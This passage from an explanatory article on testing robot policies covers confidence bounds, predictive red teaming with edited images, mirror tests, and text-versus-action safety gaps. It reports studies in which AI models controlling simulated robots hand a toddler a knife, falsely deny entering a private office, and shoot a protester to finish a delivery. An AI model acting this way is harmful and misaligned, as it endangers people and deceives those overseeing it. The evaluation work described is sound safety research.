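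Vincent and colleagues suggested two extensions. One lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and N-SCORE's bets later made this possible for comparisons between policies. The other is a bound that allows for a stated amount of distribution shift. In the simplest version, a fraction $\delta$ of the robot's jobs take place in untested conditions. Even if the policy fails all of them, its overall success rate is at least $(1-\delta)p$. With $p=99.9\%$ and $\delta=2\%$, that is 97.9%, so 2,995 perfect trials would guarantee a lower success rate than 299 would if the test had covered every condition. The tester has to get $\delta$ from another source, because the trials don't measure how often the robot will meet untested conditions.

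### Predicting failures from edited photographs

To learn about untested conditions, a tester needs some way to represent them. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, did this by editing photographs. (Red teaming means searching for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would.) Their method works like this:

1. Take the first camera images from recorded episodes in normal conditions.
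2. Have an image model edit each one according to a written instruction, such as adding a large black trash can at the edge of the mat. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate or rejects them all.
3. Feed the edited images to the policy and read out the list of numbers with which the network represents each one.
4. Measure how far each list is from those of the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, count the image as an anomaly.
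5. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of anomalies.

If $\phi(o)$ is the policy's representation of image $o$, the distance between two images is

$$d(o,o')=1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o')\rVert}.$$

The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The distance is computed from the policy's own representation, so a change that the policy ignores should hardly affect it, even if the change is obvious to a person.

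The tester sets the threshold from the policy's known success rate. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time in normal conditions, the tester chooses a threshold at which about 35% of unedited images count as anomalies. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light then count as anomalies, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

This makes the prediction right for normal conditions by construction, but it doesn't show that the anomalies are the scenes where the policy fails, since a policy can fail on a familiar-looking scene and succeed on an odd one. Only experiments can show whether the share of anomalies predicts the share of failures under altered conditions.

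### Twelve changes to a grasping task

Majumdar and colleagues trained two diffusion policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping objects. One was a standard design, and the other combined the network with a motion planner. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. The team then made 12 changes to the real scene: red, green and blue light, red, green and blue backgrounds, four distracting objects (a black trash can, a white one, a laptop and a candle), a person standing close to the table, and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 trials in all.

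| | Policy with planner | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real effects | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The method correctly predicted that the change in table height would reduce success far more than the person would, though many people would have guessed the reverse. For the policy in the paper's opening example, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

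Majumdar and colleagues say that both errors are roughly what chance would produce with 20 trials per condition. That is fair for the policy with the planner. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the observed rate in 20 trials will be off by about 9 points on average. The predictions for the standard policy were off by an average of 19 points over 12 conditions, about twice that, so they had substantial errors beyond those due to chance.

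Real photographs of the altered scenes did not give better predictions than the edited ones, with errors of 20 and 21 points. This check used only about 20 images per condition instead of 100, so the share of anomalies is less certain. Still, the result suggests that better image editing alone won't remove the error, because part of it comes from treating unfamiliar scenes as failures.

The predictions also helped the team decide what to record next. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions (blue light, the new table height and the blue background) and trained the policy with the planner further. Its success rate rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in those conditions, and to between two and five times under the other colours of light and background, for which the team had recorded no new demonstrations. Recording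 the same number of demonstrations in three randomly chosen conditions would show how much of the improvement came from using the predictions to choose them.

Some physical changes can't appear in an edited photograph. A full bottle may look exactly like an empty one, so the policy would get the same image for both. Other changes appear incorrectly. The edits for coloured light left the shadows unchanged, and because the image model edited each camera's view separately, a new object could have a different shape and position in the overhead image than in the wrist camera's. The method also used only the first image of each episode, so its predictions would not account for a person who walks up halfway through. It is also limited to changes that someone thinks to request.

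### Adding a mirror

Few testers would think to add a mirror, and a convincing image edit would have to place each reflection correctly in every camera view. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added mirrors to eight of the 42 simulated tasks in *RoboDojo*. The policies, instructions, starting arrangements and success criteria stayed the same, so the results show how well a success rate from ordinary scenes predicts the success rate in scenes with reflections.

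They tested four policies built for robots and GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model, which worked by calling robot tools. Each of the four ran 120 trials per condition, and GPT-6 Astra ran 40. One or two upright mirrors stood at the edge of the table, or the tabletop itself was a mirror. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points (95% interval) |
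|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 (34–47) |
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 (38–55) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 (48–65) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 (2–20) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 (42–58) |

Without mirrors, the five policies' success rates are within 12 percentage points of each other. On the mirrored tabletop they range from 4% to 48%, and the rank correlation between the two conditions is only 0.2. Liu and colleagues caution against ranking the policies by these figures, because the policies had different time limits. But each policy had the same limit in both conditions, so the drop in its own success rate is a like-for-like comparison.

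If VPP2's 120 trials without mirrors are treated as independent, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 65%. On the mirrored tabletop, it succeeded 27.5% of the time, so a confidence bound from the ordinary scenes would not have prevented someone from overestimating its performance there.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so for two of the policies the team repeated the trials with plain panels of the same shape. With a single mirror, WALL-OSS failed only with the mirror in 9 of 120 matched pairs, and only with the plain panel in 4. Its success rate was therefore only about 4 points lower with the mirror than with the panel. The same calculation gives these success rates, in per cent:

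| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Plain panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 68 | 26 | 22 |
| WALL-OSS, two | 68 | 34 | 15 |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 61 | 23 | 16 |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 61 | 39 | 7 |

With one mirror, most of the drop in performance came from having any panel at the edge of the table, mirrored or not, whether because it got in the way or because it looked unfamiliar. Reflections did much more harm with two mirrors. Liu and colleagues emphasise that the robot didn't touch a panel in 50% to 88% of the failures specific to mirrors, but those failures are a small part of the total drop in the single-mirror trials.

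The mirrored tabletop had the same size and position as the ordinary one, so obstruction can't explain the drop in success. On three tasks that required grasping, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%, and in 95.6% of the trials the gripper closed beside the object and lifted nothing. The experiment didn't include a new, non-reflective tabletop for comparison, so some of the drop may come from the surface being unfamiliar.

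Policies had similar trouble on real robots. On a Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded in 31 of 40 trials with no mirror, 21 with an upright mirror and 11 on a mirrored tabletop. A second policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 24, 12 and 4 trials in the same three conditions. Each policy stacked blocks in 8 of 10 trials with no mirror, but neither did so in any trial on the mirrored tabletop.

### From written answers to a robot's actions

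General-purpose models require another kind of extrapolation, because developers mostly test their safety by asking them questions in text, and a model that answers well may still act badly when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The work was done for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

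The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that these are not real-world rates, because they designed the scenarios to bring out failures. A real-world rate also depends on how often a robot meets such a situation. If one job in 1,000 involved a toddler and a knife, and the robot handed over the knife in 30% of those jobs, as it did in simulation, it would do so in 3 jobs out of 10,000. The study did not measure how common the situation is or whether the model would behave the same way when controlling a real robot. More simulations would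 narrow the interval around 30% (22% to 40% by Wilson's formula), but they would not answer either question.

The gap between text and action varies by model. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard, such as clearing a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Each of the 11 tasks came in six forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and the information revealing the hazard was available in every form. Across the six models, the share of trials with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm.

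All of that increase came from the three models whose weights are public. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looked as safe as the two GPT models in chat, but its rate of unsafe actions rose from 2% there to 80% with a simulated arm. For the other three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), the average change was −1 point, with an interval from −13 to 8. Claude Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in 11% to 31% of trials, depending on the form of the task, with no upward trend. So a chat test predicts reasonably well how often some models will act unsafely with a simulated arm, but is badly wrong for others.

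The results for Claude seem to conflict with those of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, but the two studies used different scenarios and different versions of Fable. Alt also had an operator push back as many as three times when a model refused, both in chat and with the arm, which gave the models more chances to fail in chat.

In 73% of the trials that ended in an unsafe action, the model had pointed out the hazard beforehand. A test that only measures whether a model can spot the hazard would therefore miss many of these failures.

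Both studies tested models only in simulation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares models' refusals of openly harmful requests in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. One request was to stab a baby doll lying next to a loaf of bread. Models that refused in text could still comply when they controlled the arms.

### Harm during successful trials

A policy can complete its task and still do damage along the way. In the mirror study, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell the least, but it touched a mirror in 55% of its trials with one mirror and 85% of those with two. Liu and colleagues recorded contact separately and didn't count it as a failure. In a house with glass doors, avoiding contact might matter more than stacking the blocks.

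Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, gave models control of a simulated robot with a gun and told them to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then went on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. A test that counted only deliveries would record a success whenever the package arrived, even if the robot had shot someone.

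Even when harm counts as a failure, the overall success rate can hide it. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of trials and injures someone in one trial in 1,000. Preventing every injury would raise its success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than any of the methods for comparing policies could detect in a few hundred trials. In 100 trials, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing no injuries.

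Testers therefore need to record harm as a separate result. The formula for consecutive successes still applies, with "no harm" in place of "success", so a trial in which the robot harmlessly drops a cup still counts toward the total. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one job in 10,000, testers need 29,956 consecutive trials without harm, or about 500 hours at a minute each.

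Staging the dangerous situation can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a toddler is within reach in one job in 1,000, and the tester wants to show that the robot hands a toddler a knife in fewer than one job in 100,000. This would take about 300,000 ordinary trials, because a toddler would be absent from nearly all of them. If every trial instead includes a doll in the toddler's place, the tester only has to show that the robot makes the mistake in fewer than 1% of such situations, which takes 299 trials. But the result depends on the estimate of how often toddlers are present. If the true figure is one job in 100, the same 299 trials show only that the mistake happens in fewer than one job in 10,000. The trials also cover only this hazard, and they are informative only if the robot treats a doll as it would a child.

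### Matching the evidence to the claim

Suppose a restaurant chain is considering a robot that clears plates. The number of trials it needs, and where it has to run them, depend on what it wants to claim:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The robot succeeds at least 99% of the time in this kitchen | 299 successes in a row here, with starting arrangements drawn at random from normal use |
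| It also does so in the evening, under different lights | 299 more under those lights |
| It does so in at least 90% of the chain's kitchens | 31 kitchens chosen at random, with 299 successes in a row in each |
| It causes harm in fewer than one job in 10,000 | 29,956 trials without harm, drawn at random from normal use |

In the third row, the relevant sample size is the number of kitchens, because trials in one kitchen share its lighting, worktops and camera position. If each kitchen's test were always right, 29 kitchens would be enough, but 31 are needed because a kitchen where the robot succeeds less than 99% of the time still has up to a 5% chance of passing. Testing 31 kitchens takes 9,269 trials, or about 154 hours, not including travel and setup.

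Edited photographs or a simulator could help the chain decide which changes to test first, and each change that looks dangerous would add a line to the second row. They wouldn't replace the 299 trials, because even the better of the two sets of predictions from edited images was off by an average of 10 percentage points, and a claim of 99% allows an error of only one point.

The kitchens also have to be chosen at random. If the chain picks the 31 nearest its head office, they might all have new matt worktops. The robot could pass in every one of them and then fail in older kitchens with polished steel counters, where it closes its gripper on reflections.
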